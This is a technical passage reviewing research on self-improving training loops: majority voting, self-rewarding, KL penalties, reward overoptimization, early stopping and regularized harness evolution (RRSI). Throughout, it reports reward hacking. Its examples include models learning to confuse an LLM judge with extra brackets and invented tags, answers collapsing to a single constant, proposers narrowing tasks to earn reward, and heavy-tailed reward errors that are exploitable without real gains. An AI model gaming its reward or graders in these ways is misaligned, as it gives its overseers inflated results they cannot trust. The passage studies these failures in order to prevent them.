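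Other groups have found the same pattern. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), a model trained on majority votes learned to give "0" as its final answer even when its reasoning was correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under prolonged training for every model tested except one specialized in mathematics. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared voting with methods that reward a model's confidence directly. Performance rose and then fell with every method. The timing of the decline depended mainly on the original model, and adjusting the training settings didn't prevent it. They argue that all these rewards strengthen preferences the model already has, which helps only if the model tends to be more confident when it is correct.

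The more confident the model is in a wrong answer, the more of its rewards are wrong. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that voting rewards every attempt correctly when the most common answer is right. When that answer is wrong, voting rewards the attempts that give it and denies a reward to the correct ones. In the example above, 45% of attempts give the most common answer, which is wrong, and 30% give the correct one, so 75% of the rewards are wrong. If training then raises the wrong answer's share to 90% and leaves the correct one at 5%, 95% of the rewards are wrong.

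Tan and colleagues also added different kinds of error to correct rewards for arithmetic problems. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. They then compared several rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO problems, and the table gives the results on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
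|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| The model as judge | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Pooled votes of two models | 37.5% | 52.8% |

Training with majority voting raised average accuracy by 7.3 points, but the model solved fewer problems when given eight attempts. It had probably become more consistent on problems it often got right and stopped solving some that it used to solve occasionally. Training with the model as judge of its own answers left it worse than before training.

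The two pooled models trained on different questions, and the method also gave less weight to doubtful majority answers. Their results came close to those of training on correct answers. This fits the diagnosis of shared errors, because two models that make different mistakes are less likely to confirm each other's.

### Why shared errors matter more than frequent ones

Majority voting works well at first even though many of its labels are wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that each training step adds up the weight changes from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to one set of weights. In the models they measured, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A single wrong label therefore does little harm, but wrong labels matter if many of them push the weights in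 the same direction.

In a batch of B questions, the correct signal grows in proportion to B, while the total of errors in unrelated directions grows in proportion to √B, so the relative error shrinks as 1/√B. If the errors share a direction, their total also grows in proportion to B, and a larger batch doesn't reduce the relative error.

Random mistakes in the rewards are an extreme case of unrelated errors. Suppose each reward r, which is 0 or 1, has a probability ε of being flipped. Its expected value is then ε + (1 − 2ε)·r. The constant ε cancels because training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question. If ε is below 50%, random flips therefore multiply the expected step by 1 − 2ε, which shrinks it without changing its direction.

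To test this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and calculated the training step that different rewards would produce. They flipped some correct rewards at random and others by a rule that chose the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. In the table, 1 means the expected step has the same direction as with correct rewards, 0 means the directions are unrelated, and a negative number means the step goes partly the wrong way. Values just above 1 are due to estimation error.

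| Errors in the reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Agreement with the correct direction |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Random flips | 31% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |

The majority vote's errors were about as unrelated as a random reward's. In the first batch for a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined step still improved the model's expected performance on 82% of them.

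Random errors shrink the useful part of each step. Tan and colleagues found that raising the rate of random errors slowed training and eventually made it collapse. A good direction at each step also doesn't guarantee a good result. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, 20 steps of training with voting raised the larger model's majority-vote accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with correct answers raised it to 84.5%. Over the nine steps they examined, voting errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would.

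These runs were also far shorter than the 400 to 600 steps after which Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy fall. Plausibly, a model's early mistakes are specific to each question and become shared across questions as its answers converge, which would reconcile the two results. Once the model begins answering "1" to everything, every wrong label pushes it in the same direction. Fixing the labels in advance prevents this but may slow learning. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the frozen original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but recovered much less of the correct training step.

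Developers can check whether drift comes from sampling error or a shared bias by repeating the loop with different random seeds and larger samples. In the Gaussian example, which drifts because of sampling error, the distribution narrows in every run but ends up around a different mean each time, and larger samples slow both changes. Runs that drift because of a shared bias tend to end up with similar results, and larger samples don't slow the drift.

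### How self-play narrows its own tasks

In self-play the model also writes the problems, so drift can change what it practises. In R-Zero, one such system described by He et al., the problem-writing model, or proposer, gets the most reward when the solver is about 50% confident, and it loses reward for repetition. This is meant to produce problems that are neither trivial nor hopeless, but it doesn't ensure that they cover a wide range. A proposer can score well by varying a few types of problem that reliably fall near 50%, and an ambiguous question can divide the solver's answers just as well as a hard one.

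Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which proposers converged on a narrow range of problems that satisfied the reward, leaving the solver with little new material. This loss of variety can sustain itself, just as the loss of a rare answer can. If the proposer stops writing geometry problems, it earns no reward for them, and nothing in the loop pushes it back toward geometry. The solver's success rate on the proposer's problems can rise the whole time.

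Accurate grading doesn't prevent this, because every answer in a narrow set of problems can be correct. One study that Chen and colleagues review treats the choice of problems and the accuracy of rewards as separate controls, and finds that self-play tends to collapse when either fails. A model's accuracy can also collapse even when an external reward is correct. Behaviour the loop never scores, such as refusing dangerous requests, can change without affecting the reward.

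Some of the narrowing may come from the models themselves rather than from the proposer's reward. Chen and colleagues also cite work in which long conversations between language models drifted towards the same few patterns regardless of the opening topic.

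## Regularizing weight updates: KL penalties, reference models and early stopping

Regularization limits how far each update can move the model, but it doesn't correct a biased training signal. It limits improvements as well as mistakes, so its value depends on how much of each the signal contains.

### The KL penalty and its optimum

The usual way to limit an update is to train the model to maximize

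J(q) = E[r(y)] − b · KL(q‖p)

Here p is the reference model, q is the model in training, r(y) is the reward for answer y, and the average is over answers from q. The number b sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the push b in the one-variable model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to work on optimal control in the 2000s, which researchers began adapting to language models in 2019. When b = 0, the objective does not depend on p.

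The best possible q has a simple form. Let Z be the sum of p(y)·exp(r(y)/b) over all answers, and define

q\*(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = b·log(q\*(y)/p(y)) + b·log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into J(q) = b·log Z − b·KL(q‖q\*). The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero when q equals q\* and negative otherwise, so q\* is the optimum. Under q\*, each answer's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/b), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

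If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight b, no answer can become more than exp(1/b) times as likely as it was under the reference model. That factor is 2.7 for b = 1 and about 22,000 for b = 0.1, so a weak penalty allows very large changes.

A small divergence also limits changes in behaviour that nobody scores. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is D, the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 can change by at most √(D/2). With a divergence of 0.02, for example, a model's refusal rate can change by at most 10 percentage points. This limit applies only to the kinds of prompts that appear in training, because training doesn't measure the divergence on others.

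### Fixed and moving references

Suppose b = 1, the reference model gives the correct answer 10% of the time, and the reward is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others. The optimum gives the correct answer 0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9) = 23% of the time. More rounds with the same reference and rewards leave the figure at 23%, because the optimum hasn't changed.

If the finished model becomes the reference for the next round, the penalty starts again from zero. The probability of the correct answer rises to 45% after two rounds, 69% after three and 94% after five. After k rounds, the model's probability of giving answer y is proportional to p(y)·exp(k·r(y)/b). Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the same distribution is optimal for a fixed reference with a weaker penalty,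 b/k.

Errors compound in the same way. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's answers is worthless, but the grader mistakenly gives it a reward of 2. The table shows what happens when we update the reference model every round.

| Rounds completed | Correct answer | Overrated answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 23.1% | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| 2 | 43.7% | 3.2% | 0.50 |
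| 3 | 60.7% | 12.2% | 0.85 |
| 5 | 39.3% | 58.3% | 1.56 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 2.00 |

With a fixed reference, the model would stay at its round-one values. Moving the reference more than doubles the share of correct answers by round three, but later rounds almost eliminate them, even as the average reward keeps rising. The effect of the grader's mistake accumulates because each round applies the same mistake to a model already changed by the previous round.

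### Reward overoptimization

Researchers call this rise and fall reward overoptimization. They first studied it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model trains on the reward model's scores. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the effect measurable by replacing the people with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that the learned reward model's score almost always keeps rising, while the gold score rises for a while and then often falls. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem but don't remove it.

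That work trained the reward model once. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated the whole process for four rounds, and in each round the gold model compared new answers from the current model. The language model had 410 million parameters, the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the model's divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high divergence.

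The result depended heavily on which weights each round started from. Wolf and colleagues compared three choices:

- Restarting from the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. The gold score improved from round to round, though the gains had become small after three rounds.
- Continuing from the latest model was the least reliable. The model overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four.
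- Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but it didn't rescue the runs that had gone furthest wrong.

Restarting works because the reward model carries progress from round to round, while mistakes in the language model's weights are discarded. The reward model did best when it trained on the comparisons from every round so far, which also made its training longer each time. However, each round must repeat the language model's training from the beginning and can't build on the skills added in the previous round. The experiment also supplied fresh, correct judgments in each round. In a system that grades its own outputs, a restarted model could learn the same mistakes again from the same grader.

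### Resetting the reference in long training runs

Developers update the reference model during training because a fixed one eventually limits progress. According to a later update of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary training stalled after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty came to dominate the objective. ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged training, periodically replaces the reference with a copy of the current model and clears the optimizer's state, the running averages that determine the size of each weight change.

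In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) applied the same technique to a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA. They trained it in eight successive runs on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instruction following, mostly with automatic checks of the answers. When they simply extended the first run, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, training stabilized and scores began rising again. Overall, accuracy rose by about 15 points in mathematics and 14 in programming.

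It is hard to say how much of this came from moving the reference, because each reset also cleared the optimizer's state, and the researchers changed the training data, the rewards and the number of attempts per problem between runs. They also used validation scores to decide when to intervene, and the validation set included parts of the benchmarks on which they reported the final results. The KL penalty was tiny, with b = 0.0001. For rewards between 0 and 1, the exact optimum could then make an answer exp(10,000) times as likely as under the reference model. A penalty that small can affect how the model changes during training, but it doesn't limit where the model eventually ends up. This also helps explain why a small KL penalty failed to stop the majority-vote collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, since the repeated answer "1" earned the full reward.

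Ackermann and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained four small models to summarize Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to judge the results against reference summaries. Resetting the reference every 200 steps raised the win rate for three of the four:

| Model | Fixed reference | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
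| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, Ackermann and colleagues found that no weaker fixed penalty worked as well as resets, so the optimum is not all that matters. With resets, the learned reward reached about the same level as with a correspondingly weaker penalty, but the gold reward was much higher. They attribute this to continuing each stage well after the reward had levelled off, which gave the model time to settle in a "flat" region, where small changes in its weights barely affect the reward. The reward model was more accurate there, so the next stage began with a better signal.

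The advantage didn't carry over to a set of more general instructions, where resetting the reference scored 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% for three model sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed reference. Moving the reference can help when the reward is accurate for the outputs the model produces as it trains, but it doesn't protect against a wrong reward.

### What the penalty costs

Whether a KL penalty is worth using depends on how easily the model can exploit its reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on school mathematics problems. In one version, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which was also given the correct answer, judged the response. Both versions also gave some reward for correct formatting. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

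| Model and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 0.5B, model as judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, model as judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made little difference to the larger one. When a model judged the answers instead, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. Models trained without the penalty had learned to confuse the judge by adding extra brackets and invented tags.

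The last column shows a method that needs no reference model. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient, which is large where small changes in the weights would change the reward sharply. This pushes training towards flat regions without tying the model to its starting point. The method did best in all four settings, although the researchers had not tuned the KL penalty for these tasks. They warn that it could make results worse if a reward has a region that is flat but wrong.

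Some developers have dropped the KL penalty when programs check the answers. Ackermann and colleagues cite the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as examples, while the Kimi team kept the penalty for stability. The case for dropping it is weaker in a self-improving loop, because a program may check only part of what matters, and the penalty also limits changes in behavior the program doesn't check.

### Entropy bonuses and consistency checks

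Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible outputs. In long training runs it can fall early, after which the model tries few new answers and has little left to learn from. A common remedy is to add c times the entropy to the objective. Combined with a KL penalty, this changes the optimum to

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(b/(b+c)) · exp(r(y)/(b+c))

The bonus softens the effect of the reward and also flattens the reference distribution. With b = 0, the reference disappears and the bonus becomes a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution, in which every possible text is equally likely. This is a poor anchor for a language model. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of ten tokens. If one of them is correct and c = 0.05, the optimum makes it about 500 million times as likely as any other text, but almost all the probability still goes to nonsense. Real training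 stops far short of this optimum, but a strong bonus pushes the model towards it.

*UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues for similar reasons that an entropy bonus may lower the best performance a model can reach. When entropy is below a target, its method instead skips training on tokens in correct answers to which the model already gives a probability of at least 99%, because training on them reduces entropy. Always skipping these tokens made entropy rise continuously, which also threatened stability. The conditional version kept entropy near the target in three Qwen3 models. Liu and colleagues found that a small KL penalty, an entropy bonus that switches on and off, and a rule allowing larger increases for unlikely tokens all slowed the loss of entropy.

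Variety in the answers doesn't make the grades more accurate. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tried to limit what a self-rewarding model learns from its doubtful grades. The current model writes five answers to each prompt, and both it and its predecessor rank them. The method converts the average agreement between the rankings into a number C, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are always reversed. Training then gives weight C to the current model's preferred order and 1 − C to the opposite order.

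This adjustment stops each preference pair from pushing the model to favour the better answer without limit. The loss for a pair is now lowest when the model's implied probability of preferring the better answer is C. If the two models agree 73% of the time, training aims for 73% confidence.

Wang, He and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 billion parameters. They compared it with ordinary self-rewarding, with a simpler penalty for moving away from the reference, and with an external reward model that had access to the correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

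| Method | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| With reference penalty | 81.0% | 81.8% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| With consistency check | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| External grader | 83.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

Llama 3 started at 80.2% and Llama 2 at 49.4%. For Llama 2, both forms of regularization prevented most of the damage from self-rewarding, but only the external grader produced a large improvement. Llama 2 made too few accurate judgments to learn from, and regularization couldn't supply more.

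Agreement between a model and its predecessor is also weak evidence that either is right, because they share most of their errors. By the second round, Llama 3's consistency score had reached 0.92, but Wang, He and colleagues report that the method ranked pairs of answers correctly no more than 70% of the time.

### When the reward can be wildly wrong

A KL penalty only slightly discourages a model from making very rare answers more common, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of their rarity. Suppose the reward is too high by more than x with probability 1/x³. Then one in a trillion of the reference model's outputs is overrated by more than 10,000. A model that produces such outputs 1% of the time gains at least 100 in average reward, but its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.22. It can give ordinary answers the other 99% of the time, so it need not be any more useful than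 before.

This depends on the errors having a "heavy tail", meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than exponentially as x grows. If that chance were exp(−x) instead, the one-in-a-trillion errors would start at about 28, and the same shift would add only about 0.3. More generally, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that weakening the KL penalty can lead to models with arbitrarily high true value when errors are light-tailed, but that when errors are heavy-tailed, some models earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no more useful than the original model.

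The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to have light tails, so their result is a warning about other rewards, such as real-world measurements. It doesn't apply to rewards with fixed limits, such as pass or fail. Such rewards can still be wrong, as the math judge was, but no single answer can score high enough to outweigh everything else.

Replacing the KL divergence with χ², the sum of (q(y) − p(y))²/p(y) over all answers, penalizes shifts toward rare answers much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example, the shift has a KL divergence of 0.22 but a χ² of 100 million. The average reward can rise by at most √(χ² · V), where V is the variance of the reward under the reference model. If V is finite, a small χ² guarantees that errors have a small effect.

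In 2024, Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed adding a chi-squared term to training on preference pairs to reduce overoptimization. This also slows learning of good answers that are still rare. In the earlier example, with b = 1 and a correct answer at 10%, the optimum is 14.5% with a chi-squared penalty, compared with 23% with a KL penalty. If the correct answer started at 0.1%, it would grow only 1.5-fold with the chi-squared penalty, compared with 2.7-fold with KL.

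### When repeated regularization removes too much

A moving reference weakens regularization over time, but other loops strengthen it. In self-distillation, each new model learns to reproduce the previous model's outputs, often with a penalty that favours simpler solutions. If the original labels are used only in the first round, each later round applies the penalty to outputs that earlier rounds have already simplified.

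In a linear model with a penalty on the squared size of its weights, each round multiplies each independent component of the pattern in the data by d/(d + c), where d is the strength of the component and c is the strength of the penalty. Over t rounds, the component is multiplied by (d/(d + c))ᵗ. With c = 1, a component of strength 9 keeps 90% of its size after one round and 59% after five, while a component of strength 1 keeps 50% and 3%.

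Weak components often contain much of the noise, so a round or two can help, but subtle real patterns are weak too. Hossein Mobahi, Mehrdad Farajtabar and Peter Bartlett analysed a more general version in 2020 and also found that a few rounds may reduce overfitting, while further rounds cause underfitting. A developer who tests the penalty in only one round could choose a value that looks reasonable for that round but removes most of the useful signal over ten.

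### Early stopping and going back to an earlier checkpoint

Another way to limit an update is to stop training sooner. If each step closes 10% of the remaining gap for a strong pattern and 0.1% for a weak one, then after 20 steps the model has learned 88% of the strong pattern and 2% of the weak one. Early stopping therefore resembles a penalty for leaving the starting weights, and it saves computation, but someone has to decide when to stop. That decision needs a more trustworthy score than the model's own reward, which may keep rising as its accuracy falls.

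*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a paper from Meta, tested several ways of preventing collapse. The main experiments trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on competitive programming problems. Each program the model wrote earned a reward of 1 only if it passed all the tests. The basic training method was REINFORCE, which makes successful attempts more likely. In one 200-step diagnostic run with a single random seed, the pass rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200.

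If the collapse was real, it was not ordinary reward overoptimization, because the reward itself fell. The model hadn't raised its score by exploiting a flaw in the grader. A model that fails every problem scores lower than the untrained model, with or without a KL penalty. The training steps must have moved the model away from the optimum, and changing the optimum with a KL penalty wouldn't necessarily have prevented that. Lin attributes the collapse to training that narrowed the model around a few brittle patterns.

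Lin then trained the model for three rounds of 50 steps, with and without a KL penalty. One setting, with b = 0.05, is labeled "EWC-style", but the experiment didn't test elastic weight consolidation (EWC). EWC adds a penalty of c·Fᵢ·(wᵢ − wᵢ\*)² for moving each weight wᵢ from its stored value wᵢ\*, where Fᵢ measures how much the model's outputs depend on that weight. Lin's version penalized changes in the outputs instead. The table gives the pass rate at the end of each round.

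| Penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 75% | 22% |
| KL, b = 0.05 | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| KL, b rising from 0.01 to 0.03 | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Lin concludes that the penalties failed to prevent collapse and made recovery harder by anchoring each round to a damaged model, but the scores are too noisy to support much of a conclusion. Each step's score came from 16 attempts at one randomly chosen problem. With the rising penalty, the model scored 0% at the end of the first round and 63% at the start of the second, which began from the checkpoint the first had just produced. If Lin is right, a reference fixed at the original model might have done better.

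A test of earlier checkpoints has the same weakness. Lin restarted training from steps 50, 100 and 150 of the diagnostic run. After 20 more steps, the pass rates were 81%, 77% and 0%, but the averages over those 20 steps were 27%, 31% and 24%.

The longer experiments are more informative because they used several random seeds. Each chain had ten rounds of up to 20 steps. With early stopping, if the score peaked at step n of one round, the next round started from that checkpoint and ended at step n + 3, or at step 8 if that was later. Lin also tried GRPO, a variant of REINFORCE that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

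| Method | Final pass rate | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% [5.2, 18.3] | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% [14.1, 28.0] | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% [15.7, 25.1] | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% [0.0, 28.1] | 3 |

Early stopping nearly doubled REINFORCE's average result and used about 45% less computing time, though the intervals overlap and only three chains used it. GRPO without early stopping did almost as well. Combining GRPO with early stopping gave mixed results. Two seeds finished 2.7 and 3.7 points above the matching GRPO-only runs. The third was at about 33% after nine rounds but fell to zero in the tenth, while the matching GRPO-only run finished at 11.3%.

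None of these averages exceeds the untrained model's 25% on Lin's held-out Python problems. If the scores are comparable, early stopping and GRPO mostly prevented losses without producing a net improvement. The losses are uncertain too, because after five rounds of ordinary REINFORCE the 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.3% on one set of Python problems and 41.5% on another. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same two sets, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap.

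Lin found that the average drop from a round's best score to its last was about 17 points with both REINFORCE and GRPO. Some of that drop comes from picking the best of many noisy scores, and the same noise makes it risky to return to the highest-scoring checkpoint. In Lin's tests, always continuing from the best-scoring checkpoint reached 25.9% in a single ten-round chain. In a three-round test with three seeds, the same method ended at 0.4%, against 24.2% for ordinary training, but the seeds gave almost identical scores, which may point to a fault in the runs. A loop can easily save every checkpoint, but choosing among them requires a larger and more stable test than training scores provide.

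## Regularizing edits to an agent's prompts, tools and code

In a harness loop, regularization has to act on the edits themselves, and a few lines of new code can change an agent's behaviour completely. Xia and colleagues developed Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement (RRSI) for this purpose. It lets the loop change any part of the harness but limits how the loop proposes changes and which ones it keeps.

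In each round, a language model analyzes the incumbent's failures on a fixed set of tasks and proposes two candidates for the gate to evaluate.

### Limits on the proposer

An edit budget caps the number of separate edits in one candidate. In round t of a run of T rounds, the budget is

b(t) = b_min + (b_max − b_min) · ½ · (1 + cos(πt/T))

rounded to a whole number. A budget that falls from 5 to 1 over ten rounds passes 3 at the midpoint, where the cosine is zero. In the experiments the budget started at 3 or 4 and fell to 1 over 20 or 40 rounds. Early candidates can therefore combine changes that only work together. Later ones are easier to interpret, because when a candidate contains four edits the loop records the same change in score for all four, and a useless edit can take credit for a useful one.

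The budget limits the number of edits but not their size. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a single edit, the stored Lady Gaga answer, lowered 13 test scores.

For every edit it tests, the loop also records the component changed, why the edit was supposed to help, the new code, the effect on score and cost, and the gate's decision. The proposer reads this record so that it doesn't keep retesting failed ideas, since each retest would be another chance of a lucky score. But one unlucky score can count against a good idea for the rest of the run.

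Two more rules use the record. If the score has risen by no more than the test's noise over the last three rounds, the loop reserves one of the two candidates for a kind of component the run hasn't tried. This stops the proposer from rewriting prompts indefinitely without trying other components, such as memory. Under the second rule, pruning, the loop flags components whose edits have produced no measured gain in the last four or five rounds and instructs the proposer to remove them. As formally defined, pruning also flags a component that the loop hasn't edited in that time, even if an earlier edit to it helped. A deletion still has to pass the gate, which limits the harm.

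### Rules for accepting a candidate

Before any testing, a critic (another language model call) reads the changed code and rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the evolution tasks. It judges the code, not the proposer's explanation, which may name the tasks the edit is meant to fix. Because rejected edits are never tested, they can't earn high scores and become the basis for later rounds.

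In the coding run, the critic screened 38 candidate edits and rejected one because it changed a component other than the one it declared. The critic caught no leaks. There may have been none, but Claude Opus 4.8 was both proposer and critic, and a model may miss the same things in both roles.

The next rule is that a candidate may not score below the best score so far by more than a noise band. Xia and colleagues measure this band before the run by testing the unchanged harness several times. In the coding run it was 3 passes in 178 trials, or 1.7 points. If the rule used the current score instead, the loop could lose 1.7 points in each of 20 rounds, 34 points in all, without breaking the rule.

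Extra running cost has to be earned. For a gain larger than the noise band, the gate requires

ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ · ΔS

where ΔC is the relative increase in tokens per trial and ΔS is the gain in score. The settings for coding allow 10% more tokens plus another 25% for each additional pass. In the first coding round, both candidates told the agent to check its work before finishing. One gained seven passes, enough to justify up to 185% more tokens, and the gate accepted it. The other gained three passes, which was no more than the noise band, and used 26% more tokens, so the gate rejected it.

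A candidate whose gain lies within the band can still pass the gate if it saves tokens or adds a kind of component that no accepted edit has used. In the coding run, this step ignored the candidate's change in score, so a candidate could pass without evidence that it performed better.

The band guards only roughly against luck. If it equals the average gap between two runs of the same harness, and errors are normally distributed, a candidate no better than the incumbent will beat it by more than the band about 21% of the time. The rule also doesn't adjust for the number of candidates tested.

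### The analogy with L0, L1 and L2 penalties

In statistics, regularization often means a penalty on a model's coefficients. An L0 penalty counts the nonzero coefficients. An L1 penalty, or lasso, adds up the coefficients' absolute values and tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero. An L2 penalty, or ridge, adds up their squares and shrinks all the coefficients without removing any.

Xia and colleagues compare the edit budget to L0 regularization, pruning to L1 and the cost rule to L2, explicitly as analogies. RRSI doesn't minimize any of these penalties, and prompts and tools aren't coefficients of one equation. The edit budget is the closest match because it limits a count, but it counts the edits in one update, not the parts of the finished harness. Pruning resembles L1 only in deleting whole parts, and the cost rule resembles L2 only in restraining the total.

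Such borrowing is common. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) places RRSI alongside TextGrad, which adapts backpropagation, the standard way of computing weight updates, to written feedback. But the theory that explains when lasso or ridge improves predictions doesn't automatically apply to RRSI, so the case for RRSI depends on its experiments.

### Results on benchmarks the loop never used

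In each of three fields, Xia and colleagues evolved a harness on one benchmark and then ran it unchanged on others. For coding, they evolved the harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. For office work, they evolved it on 120 legal tasks from Harvey LAB and tested it on 40 more, then on three benchmarks of other professional work. For engineering, they evolved it on EngDesign and tested it on Frontier-Eng. They used Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent throughout and ran each search twice.

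| Benchmark | Use | Starting harness | Run 1 | Run 2 | 95% interval for run 1's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | evolution | 74.2 | 80.2 | 82.0 | 4.3 to 9.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | unseen | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.4 | 1.1 to 4.0 |
| Harvey LAB | evolution | 89.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 | 0.8 to 2.1 |
| Harvey LAB, other tasks | held out | 86.9 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 0.9 to 3.8 |
| JobBench | unseen | 36.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 2.9 to 7.4 |
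| GDPval | unseen | 48.8 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 1.8 to 6.9 |
| APEX-Agents | unseen | 34.2 | 37.9 | 38.2 | 1.4 to 7.5 |
| EngDesign | evolution | 50.0 | 54.9 | 54.3 | 1.8 to 9.8 |
| Frontier-Eng | unseen | 17.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 1.1 to 12.1 |

Every score rose in both runs. The largest gain on an unseen benchmark in the first run was 4.7 points, on JobBench, although the abstract gives 4.3. The intervals come from resampling the tasks, so they capture only the variation from which tasks a benchmark contains. The second run helps show how much results vary by chance from one search to another, and the two runs never differ by more than 1.8 points.

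Few studies repeat the whole search. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and found that only 20 evaluated two or more runs of the loop on tasks outside development. They also prove that an evaluation overstates the true gain if its grader shares a bias that the search has learned to exploit. Such a bias could have inflated the office results, because Gemini 3.5 Flash graded Harvey LAB and APEX-Agents and supplied half of each JobBench grade. It probably doesn't explain all of the gains, because scores also rose on GDPval, which used three other models as judges, and on Frontier-Eng, which was graded by simulators.

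The office experiment also tested what happens without the rules. The last two columns give the average score on the three unseen benchmarks and the tokens used per trial.

| Version | Evolution tasks | Held-out Harvey LAB tasks | Unseen benchmarks | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |
| Without limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
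| Without limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| No regularization | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |

Unregularized evolution gained 3.4 points on the tasks it evolved against but only 0.6 on unseen benchmarks, while RRSI gained 1.1 points on the evolution tasks and 3.9 on the unseen benchmarks. On held-out Harvey LAB tasks, unregularized evolution scored 88.9 and RRSI 89.2, and four earlier harness methods that Xia and colleagues ran from the same starting point scored between 88.5 and 89.2. Because RRSI's advantage appeared only when the benchmark changed, its rules seem to have kept the harness from adapting to the style of Harvey LAB, more than to the particular tasks in the evolution set.

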